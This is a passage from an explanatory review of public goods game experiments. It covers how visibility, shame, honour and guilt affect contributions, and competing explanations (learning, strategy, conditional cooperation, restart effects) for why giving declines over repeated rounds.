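Showing contributions on a blackboard reveals both who is in the group and what each person gave. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, separated the two. Students at the University of Wisconsin played in groups of five, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.5. Each student played eight rounds in each of five groups. Some saw digital photographs of their group on the screen, some saw the list of individual contributions, and some saw each contribution under its giver's photograph.

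| What players saw | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's total | 30.3% | 39.8% | 7.3% |
| Individual amounts | 26.9% | 46.3% | 9.8% |
| Photographs | 39.5% | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Amounts under photographs | 48.1% | 21.9% | 20.0% |

Showing both amounts and photographs raised giving by 59 percent, while showing only one had no significant effect. But only 20 students played the version with neither, so this is weak evidence that photographs alone don't matter. The nine-point rise with photographs alone could well be real, and they nearly halved the share of decisions to give nothing. Shame can't easily explain that, since nobody could tell which face went with which amount. Andreoni and Petrie suggest that seeing the others makes people feel closer to them and more responsible for the group.

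Repetition also lets players give early to encourage others, and visibility makes that easier. In the version with amounts under photographs, ordinary players gave 50 percent of their tokens when their group had more habitual big givers than habitual small givers, and 34 percent when it had more small givers. Players may therefore have given some of the 59 percent to encourage others.

Two further versions give better evidence that people care about their image. In one, the screen showed contributions only as "0–14 tokens" or "15–20 tokens". The share of contributions of exactly 15, the smallest amount in the upper category, rose from 12 to 32 percent. A player who wanted only to help the group had no reason to choose 15. But about a fifth of contributions were still the full 20 tokens, which looked the same on the screen as 15, so image can't be the only motive of the biggest givers.

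In the other version, players could choose between a group account that showed their contribution and an otherwise identical one that did not. They put 52.8 percent of their tokens in the first and 3.0 percent in the second. Judging by a typical comment afterwards, one reason was that people who gave anonymously would look as if they had kept their money.

### Naming the lowest or the highest

Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Recognizing Contributors*, tried to find out whether shame or pride explains why people give more when their contributions are visible. (Samak and Sheremeta are the same two economists, with one name spelled differently.) They put 160 students at Purdue University in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds, with a return of 0.4. After each round everyone saw the five contributions in order of size. Depending on the version of the experiment, the screen showed names and photographs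 under none of them, all of them, the top two or the bottom two.

| Whose names appeared | Average contribution | Gave at least 75% in round 1 | Gave at most 25% in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 29.3% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Everyone's | 55.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% |
| Top two | 34.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Bottom two | 56.1% | 42.5% | 17.5% |

Naming the lowest two contributors raised giving as much as naming everyone, while naming the highest two did not significantly raise it. Samek and Sheremeta conclude that avoiding shame is a stronger motive than seeking prestige. The first-round results fit this conclusion, and they are the most relevant to a one-shot game because nobody had yet seen what others gave. But each version had only 40 people, and the first-round drop in low contributions from naming the lowest two was only marginally significant.

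Naming only the top two or bottom two contributors also does not fully separate pride from shame. Players left off a list of the bottom two may feel proud that the group knows they gave more, and players left off a list of the top two may feel some shame. Samek and Sheremeta acknowledge this problem and suggest reshuffling the groups to address it.

*Could shame and honor save cooperation?* by Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2012) reports, by contrast, that the prospect of either shame or honour raised contributions. Groups of six students from the same class played 12 rounds in which the experimenters doubled the pot. They knew from the start that after round 10 two of them would have to come forward and write their real names on a board. In some groups these were the two who had given least, under the words "I donated least", and in others the two who had given most, under "I donated most".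 Over the first ten rounds, groups facing shame gave 53 percent more than groups that stayed anonymous, and groups offered honour gave 48 percent more.

So honour worked nearly as well as shame here, while in Samek and Sheremeta's experiment naming the top two raised giving by only about 19 percent, which could be chance. Several differences might explain the conflict:

- Jacquet's students were classmates who would keep meeting, so a good name was worth something after the experiment. Gächter and Fehr's finding that approval needs some familiarity fits this explanation.
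- Jacquet's students faced exposure once, on their total over ten rounds. At Purdue the names appeared after every round, which gave the top two a chance to feel exploited and cut back. When the screen named them, they reduced their next contribution by about 18 of 80 francs (the experimental money), compared with about 9 when it named nobody.
- Samek and Sheremeta had only eight groups in each version, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pride.

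No experiment has tested these explanations against each other. Faillo, Grieco and Zarri, in *Peer Approval Concerns Promote Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments*, review other studies whose results favour shame. In one by Subhasish Dugar, disapproval ratings deterred free-riding more than approval ratings did. In another, by Toru Kumakawa, people gave much more after a group member blamed them, but praise had little effect. Fear of looking bad seems to raise giving in most settings, and the wish to look good seems to do so in some.

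Jacquet and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt ashamed or honoured, and they point out that the prospect of standing in front of the class might have had the same effect. They propose testing this by exposing two players at random. Some participants did describe the expected motives. One wanted to be known as the top contributor, and another wanted only to stay out of the bottom two and otherwise make as much money as possible. Another decided by tossing a coin and gave when it came up heads.

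Reducing anonymity has not always raised giving. Samek and Sheremeta cite a 2006 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and Astri Muren that found no positive effect of recognition, though Dufwenberg and Muren warn that reducing anonymity in their setting may have changed other things too. Samek and Sheremeta also cite an experiment in which an outside observer did not increase contributions of money, and they suspect that people care mainly about what their own group thinks.

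### Approval without names

Faillo and colleagues found that approval can matter even when nobody knows whose behaviour they are judging. They put 224 students at the University of Trento in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4. Everyone saw the individual contributions, but the computer changed the players' labels every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In two versions, players then had to rate each of the others from 0 to 10. Ratings cost nothing and did not affect earnings.

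Players gave an average of 5.6 tokens without ratings, 10.0 when each player saw only their own ratings, and 11.0 when everyone saw everyone's. When rating somebody cost a token, few people did it, and contributions averaged 5.3. The increase from 5.6 to 10.0 is only marginally significant, because some groups gave almost nothing and others almost everything.

Without ratings, players gave only 28 percent even though they could see each other's contributions, so visibility alone was not enough to produce high contributions. Players gave more when they had to rate each other, and those who received low ratings tended to raise their next contribution. Someone who decides only once and never learns what the others think doesn't get that prompt.

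### Whether embarrassment explains anonymous giving

These experiments show that exposure raises giving, but not that embarrassment causes people to give 40 to 50 percent when their contributions are hidden. Similarly, if a bonus for contributing raised giving, that wouldn't show why people gave without one. All the experiments except Rege and Telle's also lasted at least eight rounds, so visible players had reasons to give that don't exist in a single decision.

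In the standard game, the shame term is zero with respect to the group, but the experimenter can usually still look up who gave what. People may give to avoid seeming greedy to the experimenter, which may also be why some give when the other players are computers.

One way to test whether people contribute because others can see their choices is to hide those choices from the experimenter as well as from the other players. Laury, Walker and Williams (1995), in *Anonymity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, ran public goods experiments in which players did not know who was in their group and the experimenter could not link any decision to a person. People still contributed, although the theory predicts they would give nothing.

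Rege and Telle's students also chose in private, behind a screen, and decided only once. Their instructions stated that taking all 150 kroner would earn them the most whatever the others did, and the experimenters tutored anyone who misunderstood. They still contributed 34.4 percent of their money. Neither embarrassment at being watched nor ignorance of the most profitable choice easily explains these contributions.

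The difference between this 34 percent and the usual 40 to 50 percent cannot be attributed to the experimenter watching, because Rege and Telle's game had ten players, an unusually low return and a box from which people took money. Nobody has good estimates of how much the experimenter's presence adds to giving in a one-shot public goods game.

In a simpler game, one person decides how much money to share with a passive partner. Elizabeth Hoffman and her co-workers found in 1994 that people shared less when the experimenter could not see their choice, but later experiments by other teams did not find this.

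Participants may not believe the promise of anonymity. Samak and Sheremeta found that even a small chance of exposure can be enough to raise contributions. In one version of their experiment, players could pay 3 francs (15 cents) after each round to see who had given what, and nobody learned whether the others had looked. Players looked less than 10 percent of the time, yet contributions were about as high as when the screen named everyone automatically. Participants who suspect that somebody might be checking could also give more, though it is hard to see how anyone could have checked a sealed and shuffled envelope.

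Embarrassment could also work indirectly. Rege and Telle give the example of littering, which people may first avoid because passers-by would disapprove and later avoid even on an empty street because they would feel guilty. Anonymity cannot remove a norm learned this way, so these experiments can rule out a present audience as the main cause of giving, but not norms learned from earlier audiences.

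### Guilt

People can feel guilty even when their contributions are anonymous, so guilt is a better candidate than shame for explaining giving in the standard game. Guilt is hard to measure because it depends on what a player thinks the others expect. The false consensus effect can make people who plan to give a lot think that others expect a lot, whether or not they feel any guilt.

Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2018), in *Public Goods Games and Psychological Utility*, avoided this by telling players what their partner expected. In their model, a player loses *β* for each token by which they fall short of the partner's expectation and gains *α*, the pleasure of a happy surprise, for each token above it. The player doesn't know the expectation exactly. If *F* is the chance that the contribution already exceeds it, one more token is worth

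*α* × *F* + *β* × (1 − *F*)

on top of its effect on earnings. News that the partner expects more lowers *F*. The extra token then becomes more valuable if *β* is larger than *α*, and less valuable if it is smaller. People who mainly avoid guilt therefore give more when they learn that more is expected, and people who mainly enjoy surprising others give less.

The participants were 222 students at an agricultural university in Qingdao, who played in pairs with 20 tokens each. They first guessed what their partner would give, and could earn money for accuracy. Half of them then wrote down how much they would give for each guess their partner might have made about them. They knew their partner was unaware of this and so had no reason to exaggerate the guess.

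Among these 111 students, 73 percent responded significantly to the guess, and 95 percent of those gave more when the partner expected more. Their contributions rose by an average of about 0.74 tokens for each extra token expected.

That looks like strong evidence of guilt, but two other explanations are possible. Part of the slope may come from the table format, since Katuščák and Miklánek's participants also wrote rising numbers in a table whose rows meant nothing. This objection is weaker because Dhami and colleagues found the same pattern in a second design, which compared different people instead of one person's answers to many guesses.

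The other explanation, reciprocity, is harder to dismiss. A partner who expects 15 tokens probably plans to give a lot, since people who expect more from others tend to give more themselves. A player who learns of a high guess may therefore be returning the generosity they now expect, without feeling any guilt. The main version of Dhami and colleagues' model assumes that the guess does not change what a player expects from the partner, and they relax this assumption only later in the paper.

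Earlier evidence for guilt aversion is also weaker. In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and co-workers used the same method of passing on guesses, mostly in games where one person divides money, and found no link between what people expected and what they got. Kiryl Khalmetski and co-workers later found two groups behind this average of zero: a majority who avoided guilt and a minority who liked to surprise others.

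Dhami and colleagues also ran a version in which both partners knew that both guesses had been passed on. If people mainly feared blame for knowingly letting someone down, they should have given more in this version, but on average they did not. That result fits a private feeling better than a wish to look good, though individual students differed a good deal.

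## Why contributions fall when the game is repeated

People who play the public goods game for several rounds usually start by giving about half of their tokens and end up giving much less. The cause of this decline affects how we should interpret giving in the one-shot game. If people give less because they learn that giving costs them money, their first gifts were partly mistakes. If they give less because others gave less than they had hoped, they may have understood the game from the start and given on purpose. They may also give early to encourage others and stop near the end, a motive that someone who decides only once cannot have.

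### Partners, strangers and a surprise restart

Isaac and Walker (1988) varied the size of the group and the return from the group account in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. According to Andreoni, more than 80 percent of their players gave nothing in the tenth and last round under some conditions, which suggests that people learn to free-ride. But when Isaac and Walker used people who had already taken part in a public goods experiment, contributions again started high and fell. If the decline came only from learning the payoffs, experienced players should have started low.

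Andreoni compared partners, who stayed in the same group, with strangers, who were regrouped each round, to separate learning from strategy. Over two runs, 30 partners and 40 strangers received 50 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.5 to every group member. Only partners could gain by encouraging others to give in later rounds. If strategy explained early giving, partners should therefore have given more than strangers until near the end, and both should have given nothing in round 10.

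| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, partners | 48% | 37% | 12% |
| Average contribution, strangers | 51% | 46% | 24% |
| Partners who gave nothing | 17% | 33% | 70% |
| Strangers who gave nothing | 15% | 15% | 43% |

Partners gave less than strangers in every round. Nine of the 30 partners still gave in round 10, when giving could no longer influence anyone, and they gave 39 percent of their tokens on average. Five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they had tried free-riding and gone back to giving.

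Andreoni thought learning explained the decline no better. By round 10 partners and strangers had had the same practice, yet strangers gave twice as much, and he doubted that partners could have learned so much faster. That argument is weaker now, because strangers gave more in some later comparisons and partners gave more in others.

His other test was a restart. After round 10, the experimenter told 15 partners and 20 strangers that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds, though he stopped them after three because he could not afford more. If contributions had fallen only because subjects learned that giving loses money, the restart should not have raised them. But the partners' average contribution jumped back to within 0.2 tokens of its level in round 1, and six of the 15 gave exactly what they had given then. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then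 fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

Only three groups of partners took part in the restart, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but others have found the same thing. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemma games, with a new partner for each game. Cooperation revived at the start of each new game, even after 25 games.

The restart rules out the simplest learning explanation, in which players discover that giving never pays and then stop for good. A mixture of learning and strategy could still explain the decline. As Andreoni acknowledged, players may learn that giving nothing is best in the last round without realizing that the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A selfish player of this kind would free-ride in round 10 and sensibly start giving again in round 11, hoping that the others will follow.

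### Giving slightly less than one expects from others

Fischbacher and Gächter offer an explanation that doesn't depend on learning or strategy. Most people in their experiment were conditional cooperators, but few fully matched what others gave. If everyone gives a little less than they expect others to give, everyone then lowers their expectations and gives less again.

They estimated the rules behind this process from their participants' contribution tables and from the guesses and contributions those people made over ten rounds. People formed each new guess about the others from two things, what the others had just given and what they themselves had guessed before:

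new guess = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × last guess + 0.118

The average contribution table was close to a straight line:

table entry = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

What people actually gave lay between their table entry and their guess:

contribution = 0.242 × table entry + 0.666 × guess − 0.473

Suppose four identical players follow these rules, and each begins by guessing that the others will give 10 of their 20 tokens. The table entry for 10 is 5.2, so each gives 0.242 × 5.2 + 0.666 × 10 − 0.473 = 7.4 tokens. Each player sees that the others gave 7.4 and lowers their guess to 0.415 × 7.4 + 0.569 × 10 + 0.118 = 8.9. The process then repeats.

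| Round | Guess about the others | Table entry | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

By round 10 each player gives about 2.5 tokens, or 12 percent of the endowment, even though none of the four is a free-rider or has learned anything about the payoffs.

Contributions would not decline if players matched their guesses exactly. Four players who each guess 8 and give 8 would next guess 0.415 × 8 + 0.569 × 8 + 0.118, which is about 8. Falling expectations therefore result from the decline and do not start it. Fischbacher and Gächter confirmed this with computer simulations that replaced each participant with that person's own table. When they gave all the simulated players the same average table, contributions fell almost as fast, except towards the end, so the decline does not depend on having free-riders in the group.

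The simulation that used people's own tables followed the actual contributions closely, but Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the rules from the same ten rounds that they simulated, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The rules also don't explain why people give a little less than they expect from others. A fair-minded person with a selfish streak might do that, but so might a selfish person who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution is just below everybody else's. Katuščák and Miklánek found that such misunderstandings are common enough to matter, since their participants' tables rose even when the numbers in the rows meant nothing. Contributions would fall in the same way in both cases, but only the fair-minded person would have intended the first contribution as a gift.

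### Whether conditional cooperators stay that way

In this account, people's expectations change but their willingness to match others' contributions does not. Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution tables looked much the same whether people filled them in before or after the ten rounds, but each person filled in only one, so nobody could revise it.

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had participants fill in a new table of conditional responses in every round. The 134 participants, at the University of Trento, played a two-person game with a new random partner each time. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer none, 50 or all of them to the partner, who received three times the amount. One player moved first, and the other saw the transfer before responding. Before learning their role, all players stated what they would transfer as first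 mover and how they would respond to each of the three possible transfers as second mover. They also guessed what their partner would do.

In round 1, 67 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, who wrote responses that rose with their partner's transfer, and 22 percent were free-riders, who wrote that they would never transfer anything. Andreozzi and colleagues counted a person as stable if their first strategy was also the one they used most often in the last five rounds. Of the free-riders, 77 percent were stable, compared with 30 percent of those who started by matching their partner exactly. Conditional cooperators often became free-riders, but the reverse hardly ever happened.

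Changing expectations explain part of the decline in conditional cooperation. People who expected a generous response from their partner were more likely to remain conditional cooperators. But after Andreozzi and colleagues adjusted for expectations, the odds of using a conditional strategy still fell by about a sixth per round, compared with about a fifth before the adjustment.

They suggest three reasons for the rest. Some people may learn that reciprocating does not pay when partners are anonymous. Others may respond both to what their partners do and to the discovery that many people would never return a favour. Others may cooperate early because they could meet the same people again. The second reason can be tested because in half of the sessions first movers saw their partner's full set of responses. If discovering free-riders turned people into free-riders, conditional cooperation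 should have fallen faster in those sessions, but it didn't. Andreozzi and colleagues therefore think learning about the game matters more.

The people who changed most were those whose first answers looked most like textbook reciprocity, so nobody would have identified them as confused from a one-shot game. However, a change in someone's answers does not necessarily mean they had misunderstood the payoffs, because people may also discover during play that they care less about fairness than they had thought.

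Andreozzi and colleagues point out that many participants changed type in earlier studies that had seemed to find stable types. In one study, participants filled in a table in each of five rounds. Almost two-thirds changed type at some point, although the overall shares of the types hardly moved. In another, participants filled in three tables over five months, and nearly half changed type.

### Learning from one's own earnings

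*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined 237 linear public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49 percent in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. The speed of the fall varied widely between games, and Burton-Chellew and West used that variation to test whether people learn by trial and error.

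A player can learn from experience only if their own choice has a visible effect on their earnings. Burton-Chellew and West measured this by comparing how far a player's own choice can move their earnings with how far everyone's choices together can move them. With an endowment of 1, giving everything instead of nothing costs the player 1 − *a*, and the other players can add at most *a* × (*n* − 1). So

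influence = (1 − *a*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* × (*n* − 1))

With four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, a player's own choice can change their earnings by up to 12 tokens, and the others' choices can change them by up to 24. The player's influence, meaning their share of the total, is 12 ÷ 36, or 33 percent. At a return of 0.8, the figures are 4 and 48, and the player's influence falls to 8 percent. A player who raises their contribution at this higher return will often see their earnings rise because the others gave more in the same round.

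Burton-Chellew and West first tested the idea with another black-box game, in which 216 people put in coins for 16 rounds without knowing that they were playing with anyone. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence is 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent. Influence is 11 or 12 percent in groups of 12 with the same return and in groups of three with a return of 0.8. People in those groups were putting in just over half their coins at the end.

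In the 237 ordinary games, contributions also fell faster where influence was greater. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of inequity aversion and of a wish to preserve the public good, but none predicted the speed of the decline as well. If people disliked unequal contributions, for example, neither the group's size nor the return should have affected the speed.

This comparison is weaker evidence against generosity than it seems, because influence rises with the cost of being generous. Influence equals w ÷ (1 + w), where w is the weight on others' earnings at which an altruist starts to give. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, w is 0.5, so influence is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 percent. The games in which people can learn fastest are therefore also the games in which a gift costs the giver the most relative to its benefit to others. Generous people might cut their contributions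 sooner in those games even if they understood the payoffs perfectly, and none of the generous motives that Burton-Chellew and West proposed takes this ratio of cost to benefit into account.

Two other results favour learning more clearly. The same pattern appeared in the black box, where players could not have been generous to anyone. In 27 of the 237 games, players also saw what each member of their group had earned, which always shows that those who give less earn more. Players can learn from that however little influence they have, and in these games influence did not predict how fast contributions fell. Altruists should have kept responding to the cost of giving even when they saw the others' earnings.

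### Games in which giving everything pays best

Burton-Chellew and West also analysed ten games with a return above 1, involving 255 people. Selfish and generous players should both give everything in such games, but participants began by giving 66 percent on average. Contributions then rose faster in games where players had more influence over their earnings, though influence was low in all ten and the changes were small.

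Some players may have held back to stay ahead of the others, but neither altruism nor a wish to match a generous group can explain the shortfall. The shortfall suggests that many first-round choices in ordinary games are also poorly thought out. Players did respond to the payoffs, though, since their contributions began 17 points higher than in the games where giving loses money.

### Separating earnings from news about others

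Most experiments tell players after each round both what the group gave and what they earned, so either kind of information could cause giving to fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two by varying only what groups saw between rounds. Their 616 participants, whose answers about the best contribution and their motives were described earlier, played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4.

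| What players saw after each round | Number of groups | Fall in giving per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 points |
| What the others gave | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points |

Players who saw only their own earnings cut their contributions from 49 to 18 percent. Those who saw only what the others gave cut theirs from 47 to 29 percent.

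The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Players who understand the game can work out their earnings from what everybody gave, so showing them their earnings as well adds no information. Yet it made giving fall nearly twice as fast. In games with computer partners that chose at random, contributions also dropped more between the start and the end of the session among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with other people cannot explain a decline in those games.

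Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of seeing others' contributions as small or negligible, but their data do not fully support this. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster among players who saw what others gave than among those who saw nothing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 slower. A difference of 2.2 points a round would be a large effect, and 21 groups without any information are too few to rule it out.

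Seeing their earnings each round may not only teach players about the payoffs but also turn their attention from the group to money, much as seeing their rank may have done for Andreoni's students. This could make even players who understood the payoffs less generous. The shift in attention explains the drop in giving to computers less easily, unless it lasted until the end of the session.

Players who saw no results also contributed less over time, falling to about a third of their tokens. They could not have been disappointed by the results or learned from them. But they had time to think and reread the instructions, and they also gave less when they later played with computers, so some of them probably worked out the payoffs by themselves.

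### The restart without an audience

The restart effect had long been the best evidence against learning as the explanation for the fall in contributions. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, tested it under two new conditions. In one, players could not see what the others contributed, so they could not influence the rest of the group. In the other, people knowingly played with computers programmed to copy past human decisions.

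A restart revived giving in the ordinary game, as Andreoni had found, but not when contributions were invisible. Burton-Chellew concluded that people give again after a restart because they hope to draw contributions from others for their own benefit.

The revival did occur with the computer partners, which gain nothing from a gift. Burton-Chellew attributes this to false beliefs about the payoffs. In a preprint of the same study, Burton-Chellew also reports that giving to computers can rise over the rounds if the computers are programmed to contribute in a suitable pattern. Conditional cooperation with machines can therefore rise as well as fall, although the most profitable contribution is zero in every round.

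The result with invisible contributions has a second possible interpretation. A generous player who wants the whole group to do better also has more reason to give when others can see the contribution and follow. Hiding contributions removes that reason along with the selfish one, and a conditional cooperator who doubts that the others will start again has no reason to go first. The disappearance of the restart effect therefore shows that people give partly to influence others, but it does not show whom they want to benefit. The result with computers is harder to explain by generosity, though people could also carry a habit of starting afresh into a game with a machine.

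### Replies and later tests

Those who favour social preferences reply that fewer players misunderstand the game than proponents of the confusion explanation think. Wang and colleagues argued this for the one-shot game. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, found that telling players which strategy earns the most made no significant difference to giving, even when they played repeatedly. If contributions fell only because people gradually discovered that strategy, players who knew it from the start should have given little in every round.

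A second reply is that cooperation depends on who is in the group. Andreozzi and colleagues cite experiments that sorted people into like-minded groups, where cooperation among the non-selfish players stayed high throughout. Their payoffs were as easy to learn as anyone else's, which suggests that the difference came from who they were grouped with. Burton-Chellew and West object that sorting can change the incentives. If players can earn a place among generous people by giving, then giving may become profitable even for the selfish. This objection applies only when players know or can guess that they are being sorted.

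Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, let contributions decay and then announced a new start. Cooperation revived more when a group leader also sent a message than with the restart alone. The message does not change what a token earns, so its effect is easier to explain if people care about, or at least respond to, what they expect of each other. The effect would not show whether followers are fair-minded or are selfish and believe that their best contribution depends on what others contribute.

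The most recent test is a field study. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically of five people, took out a loan together and repaid it monthly. If the group did not repay in full, every member lost access to further credit, so each had a reason to pay too little and let the others make up the difference. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each payment that arrived on time fell by an average of 0.6 points a month, then jumped by 4.2 points when the new loan began. The decline was faster after each restart than before it.

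Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot be the main cause, because people who had faced the same arrangement for years still returned to high contributions at each restart. They argue that an approaching end cannot be the main cause either, because the lender had set no limit on the number of loans. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff instead described members who became "lethargic" or "tired of paying". On this account, members lost the motivation to keep paying, and their early payments were neither mistakes nor attempts to earn other people's goodwill.

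Unlike a linear public goods game, the loans have a threshold, so contributing nothing is not a dominant strategy. Members also knew each other and could press anyone who fell behind. Staff reminded them of their duties before each new loan, so the jump may be due more to the reminder than to the fresh start. Andreoni's players went through the whole decline in under an hour, so they had less time to grow tired of giving.
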